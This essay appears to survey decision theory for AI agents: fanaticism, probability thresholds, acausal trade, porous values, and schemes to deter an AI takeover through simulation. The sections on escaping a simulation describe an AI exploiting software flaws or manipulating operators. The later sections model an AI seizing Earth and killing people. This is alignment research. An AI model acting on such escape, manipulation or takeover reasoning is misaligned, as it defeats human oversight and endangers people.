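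Expected value theory favors the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson himself finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he argues that every way of avoiding it is worse. His simplest argument resembles the devil's tickets and relies on the same two premises: that a large enough gain can outweigh a slight loss of probability, and that "better than" is transitive.

His next argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. An AI whose utility has an upper limit ranks them inconsistently. It might accept a gamble for a few paperclips and refuse the same gamble when every payoff is a trillion times larger. A threshold avoids this because multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the probabilities. But it makes the AI sensitive to tiny differences, since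 its choice can reverse when a probability falls from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below it.

Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, affect which gamble is better. They must often also refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. Such an agent could know that it would choose the research whatever the answer to some question about the distant past, and still choose the bednets because it hadn't looked up the answer.

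Many people will still find the conclusion too counterintuitive. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results don't show that the positronium research is worth funding, but they weaken the case for Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Both men based their thresholds on risks that people ordinarily ignore, and people also ignore some risks that they shouldn't.

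### Principles that fanatics can't keep

The example of the distant galaxy depends on separability. This principle says that if one prospect is better than another, it is still better after we add the same unaffected lives, or paperclips, to both somewhere far away. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that separability is highly plausible and that it leads to fanaticism, but shows that it conflicts with a principle that is even harder to give up.

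That principle is stochastic dominance. One lottery is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In lottery W, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the lottery creates 2^*n* happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances, but each creates one life fewer than W, so W is better than either.

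If one lottery is held nearby and another in a distant galaxy, separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and Y there. But Russell links the outcomes with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. X and Y each still create one life half the time, three a quarter of the time, seven an eighth of the time and so on. Yet together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, the same number as W in both places, so neither combination can be better.

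Russell concludes that separability can't be true in general if the number of lives is all that matters. Wilkinson's argument about what we would prefer if we learned more relies on a reflection principle, which Russell finds is also inconsistent with fanaticism. These results considerably weaken the case against thresholds, because views without thresholds can violate separability too.

Russell's contradiction doesn't refute fanaticism, because it needs a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas the argument from distant galaxies uses prospects with only a few. A fanatic could accept separability only for finite lotteries and keep the argument. Russell finds that restricted versions of both principles, with stronger assumptions elsewhere, again support fanaticism. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very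 strange".

### Small risks that add up

Suppose an AI can use a faster way of making steel at each of 100,000 sites. Each use gains it 10^46 extra paperclips but has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a reaction that destroys all present and future paperclips. With Buffon's threshold, the AI ignores the risk each time and uses the faster method everywhere.

The extra paperclips come to 10^51, or 1% of the 10^53 the AI could have made safely. The probability that no reaction starts is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. The expected total from the series is therefore 0.37 × 1.01 × 10^53, or about 3.7 × 10^52 paperclips, much less than the safe total. The AI would reject the series if it considered it as a single choice, because a 63% risk is far above its threshold.

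This happens only because the risks are independent. The AI might instead be unsure whether the laws of physics allow the reaction at all, and know that if they do, the first use will start it. The total risk then stays at 1 in 100,000 however many sites there are, because repeating an act doesn't make a strange theory of physics more probable. The risk can still build up if each new experiment would be disastrous under a different theory.

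In reply to a similar objection, Smith and Monton argue that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That would stop the AI from using the faster method everywhere. Their reply works less well when different agents make the choices. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is approaching, and many operators each control a defense system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid almost certainly hits, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. To avoid this, each operator has to consider the choices the others face, including people far away whom they can't influence.

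Evaluating similar choices together also doesn't help with a trap that Kosonen adapts from the literature on money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss. An agent with a threshold of 2% holds a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.98. Otherwise, the agent has an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000. The overall chance of the big loss is 1%, so the agent ignores it. The agent also knows that if it ends up facing that gamble, somebody will offer to cancel it for free. It would accept, because by then the chance of losing $1,000,000 would be 50%.

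At the start, however, accepting the offer later would be a mistake by the agent's own rule. Keeping the gamble gives it a 99% chance of a dollar and a risk it ignores, while cancelling gives it only a 98% chance of a dollar. So it will pay a small fee at the start to prevent anyone from offering to cancel. It could keep the same ticket without the fee by refusing the offer later, but it pays because it would by then consider accepting the right choice. Kosonen's example also works against tail discounting, with a threshold of 1%.

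The agent could commit to refusing the later offer. An updateless agent, which sticks to its original policy, would do this by design. But it would then have to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could choose to lose nothing. The loss could be arbitrarily large and almost certain. Kosonen calls this untenable. It is probably the most serious objection to thresholds, because it requires neither infinite lotteries nor paperclips in distant galaxies.

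### When the strange hypothesis isn't improbable

Even a flawless threshold would exclude only improbable hypotheses. An AI persuaded by the simulation argument might assign a 20% probability to being simulated, which is 2,000 times Buffon's threshold. If its simulators again offer 10^60 paperclips for holding back, the expected value of holding back is 2 × 10^59 paperclips, compared with 8 × 10^52 for expanding, so it holds back with or without the rule. To ignore these simulators, it would need a threshold above 20%. It would then also ignore a one-in-six chance of being destroyed, and would accept that risk to gain a single paperclip.

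The simulation hypothesis can also raise strange physics above the threshold. The AI may give a credence of only 10^-20 to the hypothesis that machines in its own universe can copy matter. But if it is simulated, it knows much less about the base world. If it gives a credence of 0.2 to being simulated, and in that case a 1 in 100 chance that the base world's laws allow such machines, its credence that it is simulated in such a world is 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. An AI with Buffon's threshold would take seriously the possibility that matter can be copied in its simulators' universe, while ignoring that possibility in its own.

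With tail discounting, one sufficiently probable rich world can make the AI take improbable ones into account. Kosonen notes that someone who gives a non-negligible probability to going to Heaven wouldn't ignore Pascal's mugger, because an enormous payoff would no longer be in the tail of what they expect. Similarly, suppose the AI gives a credence of 1 in 500 to a base world that will contain 10^128 paperclips whatever it does, so that totals of that size now count. If a stranger offers it another way of reaching 10^128 paperclips, with a probability of 10^-50, the expected gain is about 10^78, and the AI gives up the 10^53 paperclips it could make at home.

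Kosonen describes a repair in which the agent measures gains and losses against what would happen if it did nothing. The stranger's offer is then a huge gain with a tiny probability, so the agent ignores it. Because this version leaves out background uncertainty, it also respects separability, and so it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

This version can also let the AI ignore some simulators, because it applies the threshold to the chance of a gain that depends on the AI's act. If one simulation in 100,000 has simulators who respond to what the AI does, a 20% credence in being simulated gives the AI a two-in-a-million chance of earning a reward. It ignores that chance and expands under Buffon's threshold, but holds back under Monton's. If one simulation in a hundred has such simulators, it holds back under either threshold.

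## Ways of influencing another possible world

An AI has reason to spend resources on a strange world only if something there depends on what the AI does, however likely that world is and however many paperclips it could hold. Bostrom wrote of using resources to gain influence in worlds with richer physics, which could mean two things.

The AI might already be in such a world. It can't be certain that machines are unable to copy matter, so it could use up some iron on an experiment that is useful only if they can. This would be a bet about its own surroundings and wouldn't require anyone else's involvement. Alternatively, the AI might be right about its own physics, but another universe might have richer laws and contain an AI that would make paperclips there in return for something done here.

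After a million failed attempts to copy matter, the AI should be much less confident that it can ever succeed, but the failures are hardly evidence about whether some other universe allows such copying. So a discount that covers only mistakes about local physics would stop the experiments but not the trade.

### Getting out of a simulation

Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers what follows if every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. Dai thinks many simulations of our universe would then be running, some of them in universes with far more computing power than ours. He hopes a superintelligence descended from humanity might reach these universes and do more good there than it could here. A paperclip maximizer could use the same methods for its own purposes.

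The AI might find a flaw in the software or hardware that runs the simulation, or find a flaw in the operators' psychology and manipulate them. The operators might also choose to let it out, either from altruism or because they want somebody to talk to or play with. If nobody intended the simulation, only the first of these is possible. Dai allows for such accidents, since a very large universe could happen to contain a computation of our universe.

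These are all ordinary causes and effects, so a causal decision theorist has to take them into account. Looking for them could also take few resources. If the AI can reach 4 × 10^20 stars and make 10^53 paperclips from them, one star is worth about 2.5 × 10^32 paperclips. Suppose that using up one star on the search gives the AI one chance in 10^30 of making 10^80 paperclips in a base world. The search is then worth 10^50 paperclips in expectation, and the AI should search. If it cuts its credence by a further factor of 10^20, the search is worth only 10^30, and it should turn the star into paperclips instead.

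Escape might not lead anywhere better. If most simulations of our universe run in worlds much like ours, as in Bostrom's simulation argument, the AI would probably emerge into another world with the same limits, and might have to escape many times to reach a richer one. Dai answers that the AI is in all these simulations at once, so having more copies in ordinary worlds doesn't reduce what it can achieve through the copies that run directly in rich ones. But the attempt does use more resources, because every copy makes it, including those that can gain little from it. The AI could wait for a period of history that ordinary simulators find less interesting, when fewer of its copies would be running in worlds like ours.

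### Influence without contact

Dai also describes how the AI could influence universes that aren't simulating it. A halting oracle is a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for all programs. If some universe contains one, its inhabitants could ask about a program that works through the AI's reasoning and stops only if the AI decides to make staples. The oracle's answer depends on the AI's decision, even though nobody has run the program. A superintelligence without an oracle might also work out what the AI will decide by reasoning about it, much as a mathematician can prove what a program prints without running it.

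An evidential decision theorist counts this as influence because its decision is evidence about the oracle's answer, but a causal decision theorist doesn't, because nothing it does causes that answer.

A partner who predicts the AI by simulating it can influence the AI even if it is a causal decision theorist. Suppose a staple maximizer in another universe runs one exact simulation of the paperclip maximizer, and makes 10^60 paperclips if the simulated AI chooses staples. The AI can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it gives each a probability of one half, choosing staples is worth 5 × 10^59 paperclips, because in the simulation its choice causes the reward. Choosing paperclips is worth only 5 × 10^52. The AI chooses staples unless its credence that it is the simulation is below about one in ten million. Discounting simulation hypotheses that heavily would therefore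 protect a causal decision theorist from this offer. It would make no difference to an offer that relied on an oracle, because such an offer doesn't influence a causal decision theorist anyway.

Another kind of influence extends to worlds that don't exist. In 2014, Dai imagined two people who don't yet know how much computation the universe can support. They think it equally likely to be about 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, which is vastly more. Tom wants as much good as possible over all of time, while Eve cares mainly about herself and the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve his million dollars if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

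Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount, but he is happy with the deal because he wants as much help as possible in the large universe, where a dollar could do vastly more good. Now suppose the universe is small and they never made the deal. An updateless agent in Tom's position might pay Eve anyway, because the policy of paying looked best before he knew the universe's size. On this view, he gives up money to influence a large universe that he now believes isn't real.

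| What the AI relies on | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the machine simulating it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operators who respond to what it does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An oracle or another mind that works out its decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| A deal with a world that it has since ruled out | No | No | Yes |

Dai applied the argument to people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates who care about filling the universe with good lives would trade away their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Our universe seems to be small, so they would have almost no votes left here. Someone who followed the parliament would therefore stop caring about what happens to distant galaxies.

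Dai wasn't convinced that anyone should act on this. The conclusion is counterintuitive, updateless decision theory may be wrong, and nobody knows exactly what it implies for creatures like us. It also isn't clear that the deal is needed. Someone who splits their money between short-term and long-term causes, and then learns that the future has less room than they thought, already has an ordinary reason to give less to the long term. The deal matters only when it requires a sacrifice that the agent's current beliefs and goals wouldn't justify. Under such a deal, an AI with a goal like Tom's would give up galaxies here for paperclips in a universe it has already ruled out.

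### If every possible world exists

Dai's routes seem most promising if other worlds really exist. But if *all* possible worlds exist, the AI may be unable to change anything. *On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis 1986) defends a view of this kind, modal realism, on which other possible worlds exist in just the way ours does but have no causal connection with it. Its section "A Road to Indifference?" addresses a moral objection to the view.

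Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, traces the objection to a single paragraph by Robert Adams. Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil in our world, since it will occur in some other possible world anyway if it doesn't occur here. The same goes for good deeds, since if I leave a child to drown, my counterpart in another world, someone very like me in a very similar situation, saves a child very like this one.

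Lewis agreed that it is futile to want the whole collection of worlds to be different, because its contents couldn't have been different. But people mostly want things for themselves. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win and wants to be the winner. Lewis thought the same about morality. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his remark that "of course our moral aims are egocentric", and his complaint that even an ethics limited to our own world is too universal. He thought the objection was a problem only for an especially pure utilitarian, who wants the most total good possible and doesn't care where it is.

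If a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips to exist anywhere and gives every possible world equal weight, and the total number of paperclips across those worlds is fixed, then it has no stake in what happens, even in the galaxies around it. An AI that values only paperclips it has made itself would not have this problem.

Cresswell thinks the objection misunderstands modal realism. For a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" means only that I *could* have saved the child, which is what makes it wrong not to. He contrasts this with an example by Mark Heller, in which Roz on Earth and Lisa on a distant planet can each save a drowning child, but a link between electrons in their brains ensures that exactly one of them will. This link would be an unusual fact about the actual universe, and Cresswell accepts that such facts could affect what Roz ought to do.

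If Cresswell is right, modal realism doesn't supply any trading partners either. Saying that some possible world contains a staple maximizer willing to trade means only that there could have been one. Trade with a universe elsewhere would require that universe to actually exist, as Lisa's planet does.

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues instead that the objection depends on one's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds a thousand dollars. The second holds a million only if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the first, and is otherwise empty. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already inside. Hill points out that they can likewise reason that saving the drowning child in front of them means one more child lives, whatever the counterpart does. An evidential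 decision theorist, however, treats saving this child as evidence that the counterpart lets the other one drown, so one child dies either way. Hill is undecided between the two theories.

This is a problem for acausal trade, because an evidential decision theorist can trade with a universe it has no causal contact with but seems to face indifference between its options. A causal decision theorist can escape the objection but can't make such a trade. The evidential agent can avoid this indifference if it is a deterministic program, because its exact copies in the same situation all choose as it does. A counterpart that does the opposite must be running a different program or have received different inputs. The AI's choice is therefore conclusive evidence about what its copies do, but needn't be evidence that the counterpart will do the opposite.

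A universe that is very large but finite doesn't cause this problem. *Infinite Ethics* points out that even if a hundred thousand other planets had suffered holocausts, the one on Earth would still have added an enormous amount of suffering. When the total is finite, an act's importance depends on the absolute difference it makes, not on its share of the total. The same holds for adding 10^53 paperclips to a universe that already contains 10^100.

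### A trade with a richer world

Suppose a universe with richer physics contains an AI that can make 10^80 of anything. If this AI wants staples, the paperclip maximizer has little to offer it. Our universe could supply at most about 10^53 staples, and the other AI could make that many itself from the matter in 10^53 paperclips. It would therefore give no more than 10^53 paperclips in exchange, however rich its world is. A richer world is worth trading with only if its inhabitants want something that is relatively easy to provide here.

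Suppose instead that the other AI is a conservationist that wants half the galaxies in every universe left wild, and cares about small universes as much as large ones. It offers to make 10^75 paperclips, using only a hundred-thousandth of its resources, if the paperclip maximizer spares half its galaxies. Sparing them would mean giving up 5 × 10^52 paperclips at home (C). The paperclip maximizer has a credence of 10^-20 that this conservationist exists (p). As in the bargain over staples, cooperating raises the probability that the other AI makes the paperclips from 0.1 to 0.9, so k is 0.8.

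| Version of the paperclip maximizer | p × k × S | Spares half the galaxies? |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 8 × 10^54 | Yes |
| Credence in rich physics cut by a further 10^10 | 8 × 10^44 | No |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | No |
| Values only paperclips its own machines make | 0 | No |
| Counts only what it causes | 0 | No |

With the lower credence, the conservationist would have to offer about 6 × 10^82 paperclips, over 600 times more than it could make, but it could ask for less in return. If the paperclip maximizer has 10^11 galaxies, each is worth 10^42 paperclips, so it would spare up to 800 galaxies for the original offer of 10^75. Discounting the credence therefore reduces trade without necessarily ending it, though the last three versions of the AI wouldn't spare a single galaxy.

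The calculation also includes only one possible partner. Another AI in a rich universe might want every galaxy put to use, and might offer just as much in return. A proposal from April 2026 considers all the potential partners together. Each universe would make what it can produce most efficiently relative to the others, for everyone who takes part, much as countries gain by specializing. If ours were comparatively good at making diamonds, we should expect mature civilizations here to fill it with diamonds, even if none of them cared about diamonds. They would rely on other universes for what they do care about, so a paperclip maximizer that took part might never make a paperclip itself.

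The proposal assumes that such cooperation works, and some readers asked how anyone could know that the other universes exist. That objection seems right but limited. The economic reasoning shows how agents could gain from trade if they exist, care about one another's universes and can predict one another, but each of these conditions needs its own argument.

Dai isn't sure whether trying to influence richer universes is a form of Pascal's mugging. He thinks a solution to the mugging might show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, for much the same reason that we shouldn't pay the mugger, but he doesn't think the cases are similar enough to make this highly likely. At least one difference is that the mugger can claim any stakes he likes, while a trading partner won't knowingly give up more than it gains. This limits the stakes only if there is a limit to how much the partner values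 the trade, which an AI can't just assume about a universe it has never seen.

Dai worries more that a civilization could get the philosophy wrong and never find out, since no experiment would reveal the mistake. It might miscalculate the expected value of the whole strategy, fail to work out what its values mean in an unfamiliar universe, or never notice that it could influence other universes. So he wants AIs whose philosophical ability grows along with their other abilities. An AI designed to dismiss strange physics might be unable to correct such an error.

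### Trade under ordinary physics

An AI that discounts strange physics can still believe that the universe extends far beyond what it can see. Other AIs could exist out there, beyond the reach of any signal, under the known laws of physics. But if physics is the same everywhere, universes can't specialize as the 2026 proposal describes. If a unit of iron makes one paperclip or one staple in every galaxy, a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer gain nothing by making each other's goods.

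A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer can both gain by compromising. Suppose each can make a bent wire that works as both a paperclip and a staple, but the wire uses slightly more steel, so each AI can make only nine-tenths as many. By switching to this wire, the paperclip maximizer loses 10^52 of its 10^53 paperclips, but it gains 9 × 10^52 paperclips for each staple maximizer that also switches.

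Under Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 idea of multiverse-wide cooperation, the AI could count on others to switch without knowing anything about them individually. If its choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose, a very weak correlation can be enough when there are many of them. Suppose there are a billion staple maximizers in distant regions, and the AI's switching raises the probability that each of them switches by one in a billion. In expectation, one more staple maximizer switches, which brings in nine times as many paperclips as the AI gives up. With only ten staple maximizers and the same correlation, the AI would expect to gain 9 × 10^44 paperclips, far fewer than it would give up, so it should refuse. The argument therefore requires a very large universe, but not strange physics.

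Some people reserve "trade" for exchanges in which each side responds to a prediction of the other, and treat cooperation through correlation separately. Dai regards cooperation through correlation as a special case of such trade. An AI that counts only what it causes would see no value in either.

Where AIs do respond to one another, they may not need simulations. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch points out that proofs are cheaper and avoid an infinite regress in which each AI simulates the other simulating it. Let *x* be the statement that both AIs cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Each AI follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that *x* is true if it is provable". A result called Payor's lemma then shows that they cooperate:

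1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because the consequences of a provable statement are provable too.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, because both AIs follow the rule.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither AI has to simulate the other, so an AI in a small universe could in principle reason about one whose world it could never simulate. But line 3 requires each AI to know the other's rule, and an AI that can't receive signals from its partner has to infer that rule from what such agents are generally like.

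Critch thinks it would be better to work out what many civilizations would approve of and do that, so that many of them respond at once, than to bargain with individual partners. He expects the result, which he calls acausal normalcy, to look much like familiar morality. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as not entering someone's home, or their region of space, without consent. This reasoning doesn't depend on rich physics, so Bostrom's discount wouldn't affect it. But Critch doubts that the norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and says that they don't solve the problem of making AI safe.

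### Bostrom's cheap added goal

Bostrom's fallback plan was to give the AI a second goal that other AIs could satisfy using almost no resources. The AI might want other AIs to build a "cookie", such as a particular data file of about a megabyte. It can build only its own cookie, so it depends on AIs elsewhere for the rest. He calls this a porous value because, like a sponge, it extends through a large volume and leaves most of the space free for other things.

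Let U₁ be the AI's main goal and U₂ the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. When U₁ is zero or more, the AI's utility is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

The number γ determines how much the cookies matter. The number ε is tiny, and its only job is to give the AI some interest in cookies when U₁ is exactly zero. (When U₁ is negative, Bostrom replaces the bracket with 1 + γ − γU₂, so that more cookies still make things better.)

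If the AI added U₂ to its number of paperclips instead of multiplying, it would value all the cookies in the universe at one paperclip. Multiplying means that cookies increase its utility by a percentage, so it will give up a share of its paperclips for them no matter how many paperclips it has.

Bostrom's example is a paperclip maximizer with 10^11 galaxies and γ = 0.1. Suppose no alien AI would build a cookie without a trade, and a trade would persuade 1% of them. U₂ then rises from 0 to 0.01, and the bracket rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001. Ignoring ε, the AI breaks even if it gives up *x* galaxies, where

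(10^11 − *x*) × 1.001 = 10^11

This makes *x* about 10^8. Bostrom gives 10^9, which is ten times too high. His figure would be about right if γ were 1, or if the trade persuaded 10% of the alien AIs.

Bostrom then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains from this trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that such values have only 1% of the decision power within that group. Together these assumptions divide the figure by a million. Bostrom gets a thousand galaxies for humanity's benefit, but the corrected figure is a hundred. If the trade persuaded *every* alien AI to build a cookie, the bracket would rise to 1.1 and the AI would give up about 9 × 10^9 galaxies, of which about 9,000 would go to humanity on the same assumptions. The mistake doesn't damage his argument, because a hundred galaxies would still be an enormous gain over none.

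The added goal works around Bostrom's two reasons why a paperclip maximizer might not trade. Even if the only paperclips the AI values are its own, it now also wants cookies that others build. It may discount simulations and strange physics, but the alien AIs can be in ordinary galaxies. However, the goal changes only what the AI wants. An AI that considers only what its actions cause still has no influence over distant cookies, and Armstrong's barrier to acausal trade would cancel the benefit if designers applied it to the whole of U.

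Alien AIs also have to guess what the cookie is. Bostrom wants a recipe that we can program easily and a superintelligence can guess, but that a civilization at our level would be unlikely to find, since such a civilization couldn't offer much in return. The guess needn't be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different data files. He warns against using the human genome. In a small universe, no alien AI would know it. In a large enough one, there would be AIs that wanted almost any given genome, so an alien AI could build one at random and expect it to satisfy one of them. The cookie would then no longer pick out partners with an origin like ours.

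Measuring U₂ as a fraction of all alien AIs gives each of them a reason to copy itself, so that its cookies count for more. Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently. They would still have a reason to prevent others from arising, so he also considers excluding any AI that ours could have affected causally.

Too many partners would also be a problem, because the AI has limited influence to give away. As more alien AIs compete for it, each one's share falls until it barely makes up for the resources needed to make a cookie. The 2026 proposal reaches the same conclusion about an agent that wants one particular pattern placed in a universe. Anyone there could supply the pattern, so competition reduces what the supplier gets in return until it only makes up for the resources used. Bostrom's remedy is to have the AI care only about the nearest *N* alien AIs, by some measure of distance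 or similarity. This might also keep strange physics out of the calculation. If U₂ covered every AI in existence, a rich universe containing 10^30 times as many AIs as ours would almost entirely determine the fraction.

Finally, other civilizations may build AIs that want cookies too. If aliens will make our AI's kind of cookie for someone else anyway, our AI can benefit without giving anything in return, and if every AI reasons like this, hardly any trade takes place. Bostrom suggests counting a cookie only if aliens built it specifically to trade with our AI. His test is whether there is one more cookie of that type than there would have been if our AI had wanted a different type. Designers would then have to tell the AI how to work out what distant aliens would have done if its own goal had been different, which is much harder to program than a preference for a data file.

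## Threats and offers from simulators

An AI that has taken control of the Earth might kill everyone because it has another use for the planet. It might hesitate if it thought it could be in a simulation whose operators wanted to see how it treated people. Discounting simulation hypotheses would remove this reason for restraint, so it matters whether the reason is sound.

### Nelson's deterrent

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people could deter a dangerous AI before it existed. He imagined two futures. In one, somebody builds a friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate a number C to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet and built self-replicating machines, and it is about to turn the Earth into a computer, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

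Nelson planned to make a public promise straight away. If the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to run a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, he will switch it off before it can calculate C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 will have read this promise, and it can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. It may therefore spare humanity to improve its chances of getting C.

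He also had a version in which he would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one.

The friendly AI couldn't simulate every possible rogue AI. One commenter pointed out that a rogue AI might want digits of pi, large primes or constants that particular mathematicians care about. Another replied that a random sample would be enough, as long as each rogue AI that might exist has a high enough credence of being in it.

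Bostrom calls a related idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarizes the idea this way: an AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways the simulators will reward. One reader asked why Bostrom considered this more likely than "misanthropic capture", since the simulators might not share our values.

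### Matolcsi's offer

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi turns the deterrent into an offer. Suppose a human civilization succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to control much of its universe. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators want it to do three things:

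- It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise doesn't harm people.
- It rewrites itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years.
- It does this before it becomes intelligent or well informed enough to work out whether it is in such a simulation.

If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, they stop it, and it can then expect at most a server to run on.

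An unsimulated AI has the same evidence as a simulated one, so it has the same reason to comply. It can comply and still take every planet except Earth. As it spreads through space, it will become more confident that it is unsimulated, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much. But by then it will have built the rule against harming humans into itself.

Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it left some humans alive and free, and ten more if it improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants accepted.

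He admits that this does little to prevent killing during the takeover. Ten Earths contain enough matter for about 6 × 10^28 paperclips. If using nuclear weapons raised the AI's chance of winning all the reachable galaxies by one in a billion, that would be worth 10^44 paperclips.

### Why sparing humans has to be cheap

Suppose the only possibilities are that the AI is unsimulated or that simulators of this kind are running it. Let p be its credence that they are. Complying earns it ten planets if it is in the simulation and loses it one planet if it isn't, so it should comply when

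p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true if p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI may give up far more than the Earth's matter, though. The fastest way to start colonizing space might be to turn the whole planet into factories, which would make it uninhabitable, so sparing humanity could cause a delay. Toby Ord has calculated that a one-year delay would put about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If the AI could otherwise make 10^53 paperclips, it would lose 2 × 10^43 of them, as many as it could make from three quadrillion Earths. To accept ten planets in exchange for a year's delay, it would need odds of about 300 trillion to one in favor of being in the simulation.

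The simulators would therefore have to offer more. Matolcsi estimates that even if aliens are also expanding towards us, a year's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by at most one part in a hundred million. He thinks humanity could spare one part in ten million, which would again give the AI ten times what it loses, so the break-even credence is still 1/11. The AI might also spend a year checking its plans before launching anything, in which case leaving people alone would delay it less.

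The simulators couldn't get much more than this from the AI. If they wanted a paperclip maximizer to give up half its galaxies, and it thought there was a 50% chance they existed, they would have to give it half of a universe as large as its own. Soares made this point in a 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Simulators with richer physics could offer more, but the AI would then need a reason to believe both that they exist and that their physics is richer.

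It might seem that humanity could strengthen its offer by running more simulations. Let W be the weight of the worlds where humans win, divided by the weight of the worlds where the AI wins. Let B be the total payment in each world where humans win, and N the number of simulations there. An AI that counts copies puts its odds of being in a simulation at N × W, but each copy receives only B/N. The expected reward is proportional to

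N × W × B/N = W × B

which doesn't depend on N. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes expected paperclips. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less consistently and pay attention only if it thought it was probably in one.

### Goals the simulators can satisfy

Nelson's AI has a satiable goal, which is fully met once it has calculated C. Letting a thousand simulated copies finish the calculation may take little more computing than running them, so each extra copy makes the AI more confident that it is simulated without reducing its reward. A calculation inside a simulation still runs on real hardware, so the AI meets its goal whether or not it is simulated. One commenter thought that a copy should defy the simulators for the sake of the original, because only the outside world matters, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI with this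 goal.

A paperclip maximizer always wants more paperclips. If it cares only about those outside the simulation, the simulators have to reward it with real planets, as they do in Matolcsi's scenario.

Matolcsi thinks humanity could ask for far more from an AI that wants only to survive or to finish one limited task. The simulators would want it to hand power to a new AI that shared human values, while keeping enough protection and space for itself. They would guarantee its survival if it did so, give it a 50% chance if it merely left humans alone, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them.

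Suppose that an unsimulated AI is certain to survive if it keeps power, but has only a 99% chance if it gives power away. Handing over power then beats ruthlessness if

0.75 × p > 0.01 × (1 − p)

or when p is above about 1.3%. Above 2%, it also beats keeping power and sparing humans. A paperclip maximizer with the same credences would never hand over a universe for a few planets.

Commenters objected that other simulators would also bid for such an AI's resources, so humans would be unlikely to get all of them. Matolcsi agrees that this part of his proposal is likely to fail. The AI might also conquer the universe first, then simulate its own early life many times and let every copy survive.

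### What the simulators would want

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that simulators would care how an AI treats us, arguing that it is just as easy to imagine an alien who would be upset if the AI *didn't* kill humans. The AI would have to weigh these remote possibilities against the resources that humans control on its home planet, which would be very useful at the start of its expansion.

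They also doubt that other superintelligences would hold the killing against it. Powerful AIs would deal with one another because each could verify that it benefited, not because they considered one another honorable. Humans aren't intelligent enough to make such deals, so killing humans doesn't show that an AI would cheat another AI.

Matolcsi argues that the possibilities are not symmetrical, because the most likely simulators of Earth at the time it builds advanced AI are the winners of that period, whether humans or AIs. He thinks humans would have at least as much reason as AIs to run such simulations. So if the AI is in one, the probability that its simulators are friendly to humans should be at least as high as the probability that humans win. He wrote the post partly so that a future AI would read it and see that some people really intend to provide these rewards.

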